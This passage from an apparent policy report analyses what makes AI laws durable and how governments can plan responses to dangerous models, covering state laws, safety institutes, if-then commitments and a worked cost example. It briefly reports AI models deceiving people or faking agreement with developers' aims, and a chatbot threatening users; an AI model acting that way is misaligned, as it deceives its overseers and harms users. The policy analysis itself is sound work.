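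The Omnibus fits her denial fairly well. It postponed the high-risk rules, which European banks, manufacturers and employers also wanted delayed. If European officials had mainly wanted to please Washington, they would have postponed the duties on general-purpose models instead, because those affect American companies most. South Korea similarly promised the United States in November 2025 that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies, and put its AI law into effect two months later.

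The case for American influence is strongest in Britain, where ministers depend on American companies and officials for access to models, and where sources in their own party blamed the delay on Trump. But those sources were anonymous and may have been trying to embarrass their colleagues. American pressure also doesn't explain why the government still had no bill in December 2026, by which time the prime minister was openly calling for safeguards that Trump had dismissed. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. If that is right, ministers may have failed to write the bill partly because other problems seemed more urgent until the attack on their own department.

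## What makes an AI policy last?

Outside the United States, the AI policies that have lasted are mostly statutes, though broad support may have done more than legal form to keep them in place. Political scientists have studied what makes policies last in other fields, and four of their theories make different predictions about AI. American states have produced enough successes and failures since 2024 for a rough comparison of the four.

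### Four theories of durability

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) argues that policy is harder to change when more people or bodies, such as a legislature or a governor, must agree to the change, and when their views are further apart. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no rules) to 10. California's legislature wants a 7, the governor wants a 3, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own position. If there is no law yet and the legislature passes a bill at 8, the governor vetoes it, because 8 is five points from his position and no law is only three. He would sign a bill at 5. Once that bill is law, he would want to weaken it and the legislature would want to strengthen it, so they would not agree on a change. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a moderate law is both easier to pass and harder to undo than a strict one. The theory also predicts that a president can easily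 cancel an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, and that Congress will struggle to replace it with a statute.

According to the theory of policy feedback, which Paul Pierson set out in 1993, policies create their own supporters. Social Security, the American state pension, turned retired people into a large group of voters who defend it. An AI law could similarly gain support from auditors who earn a living from it or companies that have already paid to comply. But policies can also create enemies, and Leicht points out that when rules target future dangers, companies bear the costs immediately while nobody's life becomes noticeably better in the near term.

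Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happens to reforms after they pass. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the agency that had set fares and routes, and new airlines built their businesses around open competition, which made the reform hard to reverse. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but left the lobbyists and congressional committees in place, and Congress gradually added new tax breaks. On this view, a law is safest once companies have reorganised themselves around it, which they are unlikely to do if its start date keeps moving.

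Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), found long periods of calm in policy interrupted by sudden change, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. A small group of officials and companies can control an issue for years while outsiders accept the group's favourable picture of it. Such a group controlled American nuclear power policy until critics changed the technology's image and took their case to courts, state governments and other committees in Congress. State AI laws fit the sudden part of the pattern. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which the states had enacted one AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. It is too early to know whether a long calm will follow.

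### State laws from California to Colorado

| Measure | Main duty | Main opponents | What its sponsors gave up | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 1047** | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut a model down | OpenAI, Meta, Google, many investors | A new state agency and criminal penalties for false statements | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
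| **California SB 53** | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Technology trade groups | SB 1047's duty of care, shutdown duty and audits | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Much the same as SB 53 | Technology trade groups and investors | A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, audits, and most of the maximum fine | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
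| **Illinois SB 315** | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Technology trade groups | Audits wait until 2028 and check only a company's own promises | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| **Colorado AI Act (2024)** | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | Technology companies, business groups, the governor | First its start date, then the Act itself | Never took effect |
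| **Colorado SB 26-189** | Tell people when AI influences such decisions, and offer human review | xAI, US Chamber of Commerce | The 2024 Act's duty of care and impact assessments | Takes effect 1 January 2027, but a court order suspends enforcement |

California fits the veto-player example closely. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered models based on their size, whether or not they were used for anything risky. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers models by size, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The two bills differed more in the duties they imposed. Newsom had also appointed a group of experts after the veto, and their report recommended transparency, which gave him a reason to sign SB 53.

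New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the bill's audit requirement was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

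Illinois restored the audit requirement in a law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as built on the same core template as the other two. Large developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

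OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, although it had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. This may be policy feedback, because a company already subject to California's law pays little extra to comply with a similar one. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators in April 2026 that the company still preferred federal rules, but that matching laws in three states could set a national direction. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) goes further and calls the result essentially a national framework. But compliance savings can't explain why OpenAI accepted an audit that California does not require. Perhaps it expected stricter rules later if it refused, or wanted to look responsible when Mythos was in the news.

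### How Colorado's law came apart

Colorado is the hardest case to explain by counting veto players. Both chambers and the governor had to agree to change the 2024 Act, and Democrats controlled all three. They failed to agree in 2025, but in May 2026 a replacement passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It won final passage eleven days after it was introduced. Since the number of veto players was the same as in 2025, their positions must have changed.

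The disagreement in 2025 was mainly over liability. Negotiators thought they had a deal during that August's special session, but it collapsed overnight over how far developers and users of AI should be liable for discrimination. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader who sponsored the Act, said businesses, unions, educators and consumer advocates had come together and "big tech" had refused. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* describes wider opposition, including from public bodies. Although companies have no formal veto, their opposition had nearly the same effect in this case.

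Governor Polis then convened a working group, and the legislature adopted the group's proposal largely intact, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Rodriguez, who also sponsored the replacement, said in CBS News's *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the original had been "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time.

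Patashnik's theory best explains the collapse of Colorado's AI Act. Because the Act never took effect, no consumer had won a case with it and no agency had enforced it. Some companies had spent money preparing, and Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) warns clients that compliance programmes built around the old impact assessments are designed for a law that will never apply. If those companies wanted to keep the assessments, they did not fight hard enough to save them. A company that has already spent money on compliance has a reason to defend a rule mainly when repeal would help competitors that have spent nothing, and before the Act's start date that benefit was still theoretical for most competitors.

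The replacement may not last either. Colorado's attorney general, who enforces it, adopted the detailed rules on 19 November 2026, but xAI's lawsuit against the original Act, which the Justice Department joined, could still block the new law. In April the attorney general and xAI jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement of the Act and any replacement. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general can't act on any violation committed before the court rules on that request or within two weeks after the ruling. He may therefore never be able to take action against a company that violates the law in January. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI might not file the request. The lawsuit fits Baumgartner and Jones's observation that opponents take a fight to whichever body seems most likely to side with them.

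None of this is strong evidence about durability yet. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, under the governor who signed it. Newsom and Polis both leave office in January 2027, which will be the first change of governor for California's and Colorado's AI laws.

### Why the safety institutes survived

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. The table compares what else changed.

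| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Dropped bias and freedom of speech, added a team on criminal misuse, kept tests for dangerous capabilities | Gained work on foreign models and foreign rules, kept tests for dangerous capabilities |
| **Staff** | Kept a technical staff of more than 100 | First director left in February 2025, and the administration dismissed a later one within days |
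| **Budget** | About £66 million a year in 2025, with more promised in November 2026 | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024, and at most $10 million to expand in January 2026 |
| **Agreements with companies** | Voluntary access continued, and ministers signed wider agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI promised early access in May 2026 |

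Policy feedback explains the American institute's survival better than veto players do. The institute has no statute of its own, so the commerce secretary could probably have closed it without asking Congress. But in October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and other organisations asked Congress in a letter to make it permanent. Developers had reason to like the institute because it offered them government expertise on weapons and hacking and couldn't punish them. Congress did not act on the request, but the letter showed that closing the institute would disappoint some of the companies the administration wanted to help.

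The work was also useful to people with different aims. A Biden official worried about AI and a Trump official worried about China could both want to know whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Renaming the institute let the Trump administration keep the testers while rejecting the politics it associated with them. So the institute still existed when Mythos alarmed officials in the spring of 2026, and companies were used to its tests. According to Platformer, officials assigned it to review the models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

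Leicht had recommended institutes for roughly this reason in December 2024. He thought they provoked little opposition when governments founded them and could build credibility for the next time politicians paid attention. He also feared that the American institute was in danger because it was tied to Biden's executive order. He was right that it would be useful later, and it outlasted Biden's order. But it survived as a small body with changing leaders, and the June 2026 order gave the NSA, not the institute, the final decision on which models to cover.

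### Strength against survival

Since 2024, states have imposed duties to publish plans and report incidents, while proposed duties to take care, to be able to shut a model down, or to hold back a dangerous one have failed. The veto-player example predicts this pattern, but the same pattern would be expected if the companies had more influence than anyone else. The two explanations are hard to separate because companies influence what a governor will sign.

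Colorado shows that the pattern has limits, because legislators there refused to create a new liability but did not remove the old one. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, but confirms that developers and users of AI can be liable under older anti-discrimination law. It also voids contracts in which one company agrees to cover another's liability for discrimination by that other company. In discrimination cases under the older law, it divides liability between developers and users according to their fault. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the law also limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

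Supporters of the narrow laws say a weak rule can lead to stronger ones. The NYU Stern centre accepts that the Illinois audit is modest, because it checks only whether a company has kept its own promises. But the centre expects the requirement to create auditors, methods and standards that other states could use to demand more. The auditors would also have an interest in keeping the law. Events partly support the idea that weak rules lead to stronger ones, since Illinois took California's template and made it stricter within a year.

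The objection is that passing a weak rule can use up the chance to pass a strong one. Public attention fades, and a legislator who has passed an AI law can tell voters that the problem is solved. A company can also write a framework so vague that no auditor could find a violation. The centre quotes a commitment that a developer "may also solicit external expert input". Scott Wisor of the campaign group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois law, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something dangerous.

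New York is the best evidence for the objection. Its legislature had already passed a stronger bill, but California's law gave the governor and the industry a ready-made weaker text to replace it with. New York ended up with a weaker law as a result, though the same text gave Illinois something to build on.

But holding out for a strong rule can also waste an opportunity. The campaign for SB 1047 produced the organised opposition that Leicht described, and the bill did not become law. On the present record, the foundation argument is somewhat stronger, because California enacted a law on its second attempt and Illinois improved on it. Building on earlier laws has so far worked only for disclosure and checking. No state has yet moved from requiring a company to publish its safety plan to judging whether the plan is good enough.

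### Review clauses, delegated updates and expiry dates

A law can also last by being updated, and legislators sometimes plan for this in the law itself. A review clause requires someone to review the law by a certain date. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, including which models count as frontier models. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), an earlier version of the Illinois law, would have given a state department a similar task. Such a clause helps keep a law up to date, particularly one with a compute threshold, but the legislature still has to act on the advice.

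A review clause makes a law vulnerable when the reviewers want to scale it back. On the day Polis signed Colorado's replacement AI law, he also signed a law requiring state agencies to review their rules every five years. He told CBS News that he wanted "the minimum amount of regulation to achieve the best outcome". An attorney general who dislikes the new AI rules could use the review to cut them.

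Delegated updates go further, because an agency can change the details without a new vote. Colorado's legislature told the attorney general to write rules on what companies must disclose, and let him clarify when software "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether the law applies. Delegation protects a law when the legislature is deadlocked or the technology changes quickly, but it also reopens the argument before a different official. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

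Delegating rulemaking to the attorney general seems to have strengthened Colorado's law. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the final rules expressly cover those two activities and require a company that refuses human review as too costly to support its refusal with specific evidence. A later attorney general could reverse both choices.

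An ordinary law continues unless both chambers and the governor agree to end it, but an expiry date lets any one of these veto players end the law by blocking its renewal. Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because its supporters could not pass a renewal. The surveillance powers of the 2001 Patriot Act also had expiry dates, but Congress renewed them several times before some lapsed in 2020. Security agencies had used those powers for years and argued for keeping them. An expiry date is therefore most dangerous to a policy whose beneficiaries are scattered, as they are for most AI safety rules. It can still be worth accepting if the law would not pass without it.

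An expiry date can also protect a policy if it applies to a concession. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives companies 60 days to fix most violations before the attorney general can sue. This grace period ends on 1 January 2030, after which the law becomes stricter without another vote. Every January, starting in 2028, the attorney general must tell legislators how many companies the office sued and how many used the grace period. The same clause ends both the grace period and the reports, so legislators may have only the 2028 and 2029 reports when they decide whether to extend the grace period.

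## How can a government plan its response in advance, and when should it wait?

Colorado's legislators could easily set the end of their grace period in advance, because the date is certain to come. A government planning for a dangerous AI model doesn't know when one will appear, what it will be able to do, or whether anyone will notice in time, so the government has to decide which parts of its response to settle now and which to leave until it knows more.

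| Design | Fixed in advance | Left open | Who decides that the condition is met | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If-then commitment** | A dangerous ability and the safeguards it requires | Which tests and safeguards are good enough | The developer at first, later perhaps an auditor or regulator | Tests miss the ability, or the developer backs out |
| **Standing capacity** | Expert staff, testing and a flow of information | Whether to restrict anything, and how | Elected officials and agencies, case by case | Nobody acts on what the experts find |
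| **Standby powers** | Emergency powers and the conditions for using them | Which powers officials use in a given emergency | The government, under the supervision of courts | Officials use the powers too readily, or against opponents |
| **Planned adaptation** | A date or event that reopens a rule, and research to inform the review | What the new rule will be | The calendar or an accident starts the review, and the agency decides the result | The agency skips the review or ignores the research |
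| **Draft agreement** | Scope, main duties and wording | Enforcement and who pays | Governments, during the crisis | Governments are unwilling, or the crisis doesn't fit the draft |

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The first step is to choose a "tripwire", a model capability that serves as the trigger. In his main example, a model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give someone with no relevant expertise a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. That person is assumed to have a college education, about $50,000 and six months.

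The second step is to state what the developer must then do. It may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also guard the weights so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both may not release or even store the model, so in practice it would have to pause development when a model came close to the tripwire.

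Developers or regulators then have to test for the ability without running the real experiment. Researchers could ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. In 2024 most tests just asked models questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these is easier than guiding a novice through the whole process, so a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a safety margin by starting the safeguards when simple tests show that a model is close to having the ability. A wider margin catches more dangerous models but also produces more false alarms.

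People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can accept the same commitment. Those who expect them next year think the safeguards will start soon, while sceptics who never expect them think developers will only have to run some tests. Stix and Maas (2021) recommended this kind of bargain for AI policy more generally in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowing from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle what to do while still disagreeing about why. But the bargain may break down once a model crosses the tripwire, because the sceptics accepted it assuming it would never be much of a burden.

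At first, developers themselves judge whether a model has reached the threshold. Karnofsky hoped that outside auditors would check them, and that governments could write well-tested commitments into law after perhaps two years. Until then, he thought, a commitment could include an escape clause letting a developer stop complying if a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. In a close race, this clause is likely to apply just when complying would put the developer at a disadvantage.

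*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model seemed to deceive people or to fake agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close, so the post argues that companies should pause now. The example suggests that people get used to behaviour they would once have found alarming. But the imagined trigger may also have been a poor one, since people have used such models for years without a catastrophe. A government writing triggers today could likewise choose a poor one, or get used to the behaviour that a good one was meant to catch.

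### Capacity and standby powers

A government can prepare itself to write good rules later instead of choosing triggers. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that developers report to a federal agency, publish their safety plans and eventually undergo audits. They also propose protecting whistleblowers, establishing the American AI safety institute in law with more funding, and hiring more experts than the government currently needs. They think the burden on companies would be small. They estimate that the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

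Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on this, because they think so much is at stake that even a 95 percent chance of wasting it is acceptable. That argument would justify nearly any precaution with a small chance of helping, but governments have to choose between precautions. Their stronger argument is that an agency needs years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so it has to start before the danger is obvious.

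Capacity alone does not oblige officials to act, so they could know a great deal about a dangerous model and still do nothing. Winter and Bullock nevertheless chose not to recommend wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish opponents. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials seemed to them to be abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries. They admit that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency.

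Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) would accept more of this risk. In their Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they propose that governments prepare powers that start automatically under conditions defined in advance. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict how an AI system operates, and call on other countries for help. Courts would set limits, and officials would have to be open about what they did.

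An automatic start would make it harder for one phone call to stop a response, as David Sacks's call reportedly stopped the signing of the May 2026 order. But somebody still has to certify that the conditions for starting are met, and a president who can dismiss that person could influence the decision.

### Planned adaptation

A government can also adopt a rule now and arrange in advance to correct it. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) sets two conditions for this. The government must have promised to reconsider the rule from scratch, and somebody must be gathering new facts for the review. A review clause alone meets only the first condition.

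McCray and his co-authors found 32 American initiatives to revise existing rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. They rejected more than half because they couldn't confirm that the agency had done what it announced, or because the changes were minor. Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without studying them, or studied them without changing them. The highway safety agency, for example, published evaluations of its rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had changed as a result. Agencies both studied and changed their rules in only five initiatives, which covered air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

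The air pollution programme is the most developed. Every five years, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) are supposed to summarise the research on a pollutant. Outside scientists check the summary before policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit. Congress also paid for ten years of research on airborne particles, timed to inform these reviews. The EPA's first standard covered smoke and dust of all sizes. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, the agency began to regulate particles under 10 micrometres and later those under 2.5. But it often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents had sued.

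In aviation, an accident starts the review. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to adopt them. All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. Agencies rarely set up such programmes themselves, because they have little money for re-examining old decisions and don't want to seem indecisive.

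Accident investigations probably suit AI better than a five-year review cycle. If a government had begun such a cycle when OpenAI released ChatGPT, its first review would not be due until November 2027. But investigators can learn from accidents only if the first serious one is survivable.

Companies also dislike rules that keep changing. Morgan (2014) describes proposing that the EPA revise its standard for burying carbon dioxide underground every eight years. An industry group was alarmed until it heard that revisions would not affect licences already issued, unless there was a major risk. An AI regulator could make the same promise about models already on the market. The drawback is that older models would stay under older rules, as many existing high-risk systems will in the European Union.

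### Draft agreements

International agreements usually take years to negotiate, so Chatham House's researchers suggest drafting them before a crisis. Governments would first agree on the scope, main duties and wording, and outline how to check compliance. They would write the agreement in modules so they could adopt only the parts that fit the crisis. They would leave enforcement, cost sharing and limits on national sovereignty to be settled when they were ready to bring the agreement into force. They could also agree on "red lines" and a set procedure, such as reporting a threat, to follow when someone crosses one.

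Wilkinson and colleagues give as their precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down HFCs, a group of coolant gases. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments were ready to accept it. This shows that an agreement can be drafted well before it is politically possible. Kigali is weaker evidence about emergencies, because no sudden disaster preceded it and the countries were amending an existing treaty.

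Postponing the hardest questions makes a draft easier to write, but governments then have to settle their deepest disagreements when they have the least time. The researchers accept that governments will use a draft only if they are willing to at the time. They expect cooperation mainly after a crisis that harms all the major powers and has a clear cause. If an AI system damaged one country and that country's rivals disputed what had happened, governments might not use the draft.

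### Why a government may need to bind itself

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government can end up worse off because it is free to change its mind. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But builders know that once families have moved in, the government will prefer to protect them. They build the houses, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency: each decision is reasonable when the government makes it, but together they lead to the result it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the flood plain would have prevented this.

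AI policy could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a government announces that, until safeguards work, it will block any model that can help somebody make a biological weapon. By the time a company has such a model, it has spent billions of dollars, customers are waiting and a foreign competitor is close behind. The government is now tempted to accept weaker safeguards. If the company expected this, it had less reason to pay for strong ones. If the government had made a convincing commitment to its rule, the company might have invested in safeguards earlier, and officials might never have had to block anything.

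A government could bind itself to a rule with a statute or an independent regulator. This makes sense if officials would otherwise be tempted to relax the rule later. But if they learn that a danger is smaller than they thought, they should relax it. Outsiders will struggle to tell why a rule was relaxed, since an official who gives in to pressure will probably claim that the evidence has changed. A partial solution is to state in advance what evidence would justify relaxing the rule, and to let somebody with no stake in the model's release judge that evidence.

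Commitment can also protect companies. After a disaster, a government may want to punish them more harshly than it would have thought sensible beforehand.

### What a government gains by waiting

The opposing argument is that a government will know more later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the decision whether to develop a natural area. Bulldozing it can't be undone, but a developer who waits can still build next year. If better information is coming, it can be worth giving up some benefit now to keep the choice open, and the value of doing so is called option value.

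Winter and Bullock apply similar reasoning to AI rules, which they expect to be harder to change than people think. But the effects of waiting can also be permanent, because nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights once a developer has published them. The option-value argument therefore favours whichever choice a government could more easily reverse if it proved wrong, and that choice may be a temporary restriction.

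The British scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that this dilemma is much more severe for some issues than for others. A biased hiring program, for example, harms people gradually, so a government has time to notice and correct it. If a model helped somebody release a dangerous virus, the government might get no early warning.

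A government that acts early may also commit to the wrong rule. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that authorities once feared train passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour, while neglecting the greater danger of exploding boilers. Winter and Bullock's example is a 1992 American law on home music recording; personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete.

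Winter and Bullock also criticise SB 1047 because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, though that figure leaves out earlier experiments and other costs. Earlier versions of the bill would have let a regulator update the definition of a covered model. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost limit to reassure start-ups, so the legislators may have given up flexibility to win support.

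Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think governments have more than one chance to regulate well, because they can revise a rule as they learn. They admit that agreement on a rule is often hard to reach and that institutions tend to prefer stability, so their argument is most convincing when a government has decided beforehand how it will revise the rule. Stix and Maas add that waiting has a downside even if the technology barely changes, because public attitudes and interest groups become more fixed over time.

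### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 argued that the timing of regulation should depend on the evidence of risk. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. In his veto message, Newsom called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

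Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies pay for much of the research that governments would use, and they choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. An AI system's effects on society are also harder to measure than its test scores. A run of successes can hide a danger, as nine successful flights did before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986.

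The three authors compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI businesses that their article did not disclose. Both points are good reasons to examine the researchers' argument carefully, but neither shows that it is wrong.

Casper and colleagues make their best point when they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. With food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures,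 including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had only one fully in place in February 2025, its safety institute.

Given this distinction, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The seventeen researchers also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, though they didn't say what regulators should do about them. Newsom rejected the duty of care in SB 1047 but later signed SB 53, which is mostly process rules.

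Part of the remaining disagreement is about where process rules lead. Critics worry that they are burdensome and make stricter rules more likely. Casper and his co-authors answer that if new information persuades legislators to go further, evidence-based policy is working as it should. But a process rule can also restrict what a company does, for example if the company may not release its model until a three-month outside assessment is finished. And process rules do not themselves stop a dangerous model, so a government still has to decide what it will do if the evidence shows that a model is dangerous.

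### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a danger from AI has a probability of 0.1. The loss is 100 if the government meets it unprepared and 40 if it has a working plan. Staying ready adds a loss of 2. When there is no danger, the plan has a 0.2 probability of causing a false alarm, which adds a loss of 10.

| Expected cost | With a plan | Reacting afterwards |
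|---|---|---|
| Staying ready | 2 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 | 0 |
| The danger itself | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| **Total** | **7.8** | **10** |

Planning is the better choice in this example only because the example assumes that the plan works. Let *q* be the probability that the plan fits the danger that arrives, and *s* the probability that the plan survives until then. The plan helps only if both happen, which has probability *q* × *s* if the two are independent. A working plan saves 60 if the danger comes, which has probability 0.1, so the expected saving is 6 × *q* × *s*. Readiness and false alarms cost 3.8. If the government pays this whether or not the plan works, planning is the better choice only when *q* × *s* exceeds 3.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.63.

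This condition is hard to meet. A plan with an 80 percent chance of fitting and an 80 percent chance of surviving only just meets it, since the two multiply to 0.64. If the next government has a 50 percent chance of scrapping the plan, waiting is better even when the plan fits perfectly. The calculation slightly understates the case for planning, because a government that scraps a plan also stops paying for it.

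A cheaper plan isn't always better. Suppose the government only hires experts and sets no triggers, and so has no false alarms. If the experts alone reduced the cost of the danger to 40, *q* × *s* would need to exceed only 0.33. If they reduced it only to 70, *q* × *s* would need to exceed 0.67, which is higher than for the full plan.

The result also depends on how likely the danger is. Even if the plan is certain to work, planning ahead is worse than waiting when the probability of the danger is below about 6.5 percent. AI researchers' estimates of the largest risks differ by much more than that, so two people could agree on every other number and still disagree about whether to plan ahead.

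### What the example omits

After a disaster, a frightened government without a plan may overreact and ban useful systems, which could raise the loss from an unplanned response from 100 to 120. Planning would then be the better choice whenever *q* × *s* exceeded about 0.48. Rules adopted in a panic can also last for decades, which would increase the loss further.

A government has more reason to delay if it will learn about the danger while it waits. Suppose a year of research would show whether the probability of the danger is 0.2 or zero, and the two findings are equally likely. The government could then pay for a plan only if it needed one. If the plan were certain to work and the danger couldn't arrive during that year, waiting would reduce the expected cost from 7.8 to 5.8. If more than about a third of the risk fell within the year, planning immediately would be cheaper. Waiting also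 helps only if somebody does the research, which is one reason to begin testing and reporting even while postponing other rules.

Plans also change what companies do before anything happens. Karnofsky thinks that with a clear commitment, a developer knows which safeguards it will need and roughly when, so it can hire people to build them. If this preparation reduced the probability of the danger from 0.1 to 0.08, the expected cost with a working plan would fall from 7.8 to about 7.0. Kydland and Prescott's argument suggests that companies will respond this way only if they believe the government will keep its word.

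But a trigger can also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Casper and his co-authors cite legal advice that companies avoid putting safety concerns in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A developer could similarly avoid a test that might force it to delay a product. Suppose a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the danger and a 90 percent chance of surviving. The combined chance is 0.81, which comfortably favors planning. If weak testing meant that the trigger worked only three times in four, the figure would fall to about 0.61, and waiting would be better. A government that relies on triggers therefore needs to require the tests or run them itself.

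## Do planned responses do better in other fields?

Nobody can yet measure how much damage a plan for dangerous AI models would prevent, but researchers have tried to do so for older dangers. The most precise estimate is for natural disasters, because they strike somewhere every year and officials record what they cost.

### Floods, storms and earthquakes

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tests whether American counties that received more federal money for disaster preparedness, such as flood defences and firefighter training, later suffered less damage to property and crops. It uses two decades of records and separates preparedness spending from spending on relief after a disaster. It compares each county with itself at different times, so permanent differences between counties, such as a position on a hurricane coast, cannot distort the result. It also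 accounts for earlier damage, because damage tends to fall after an unusually bad year whatever the government does.

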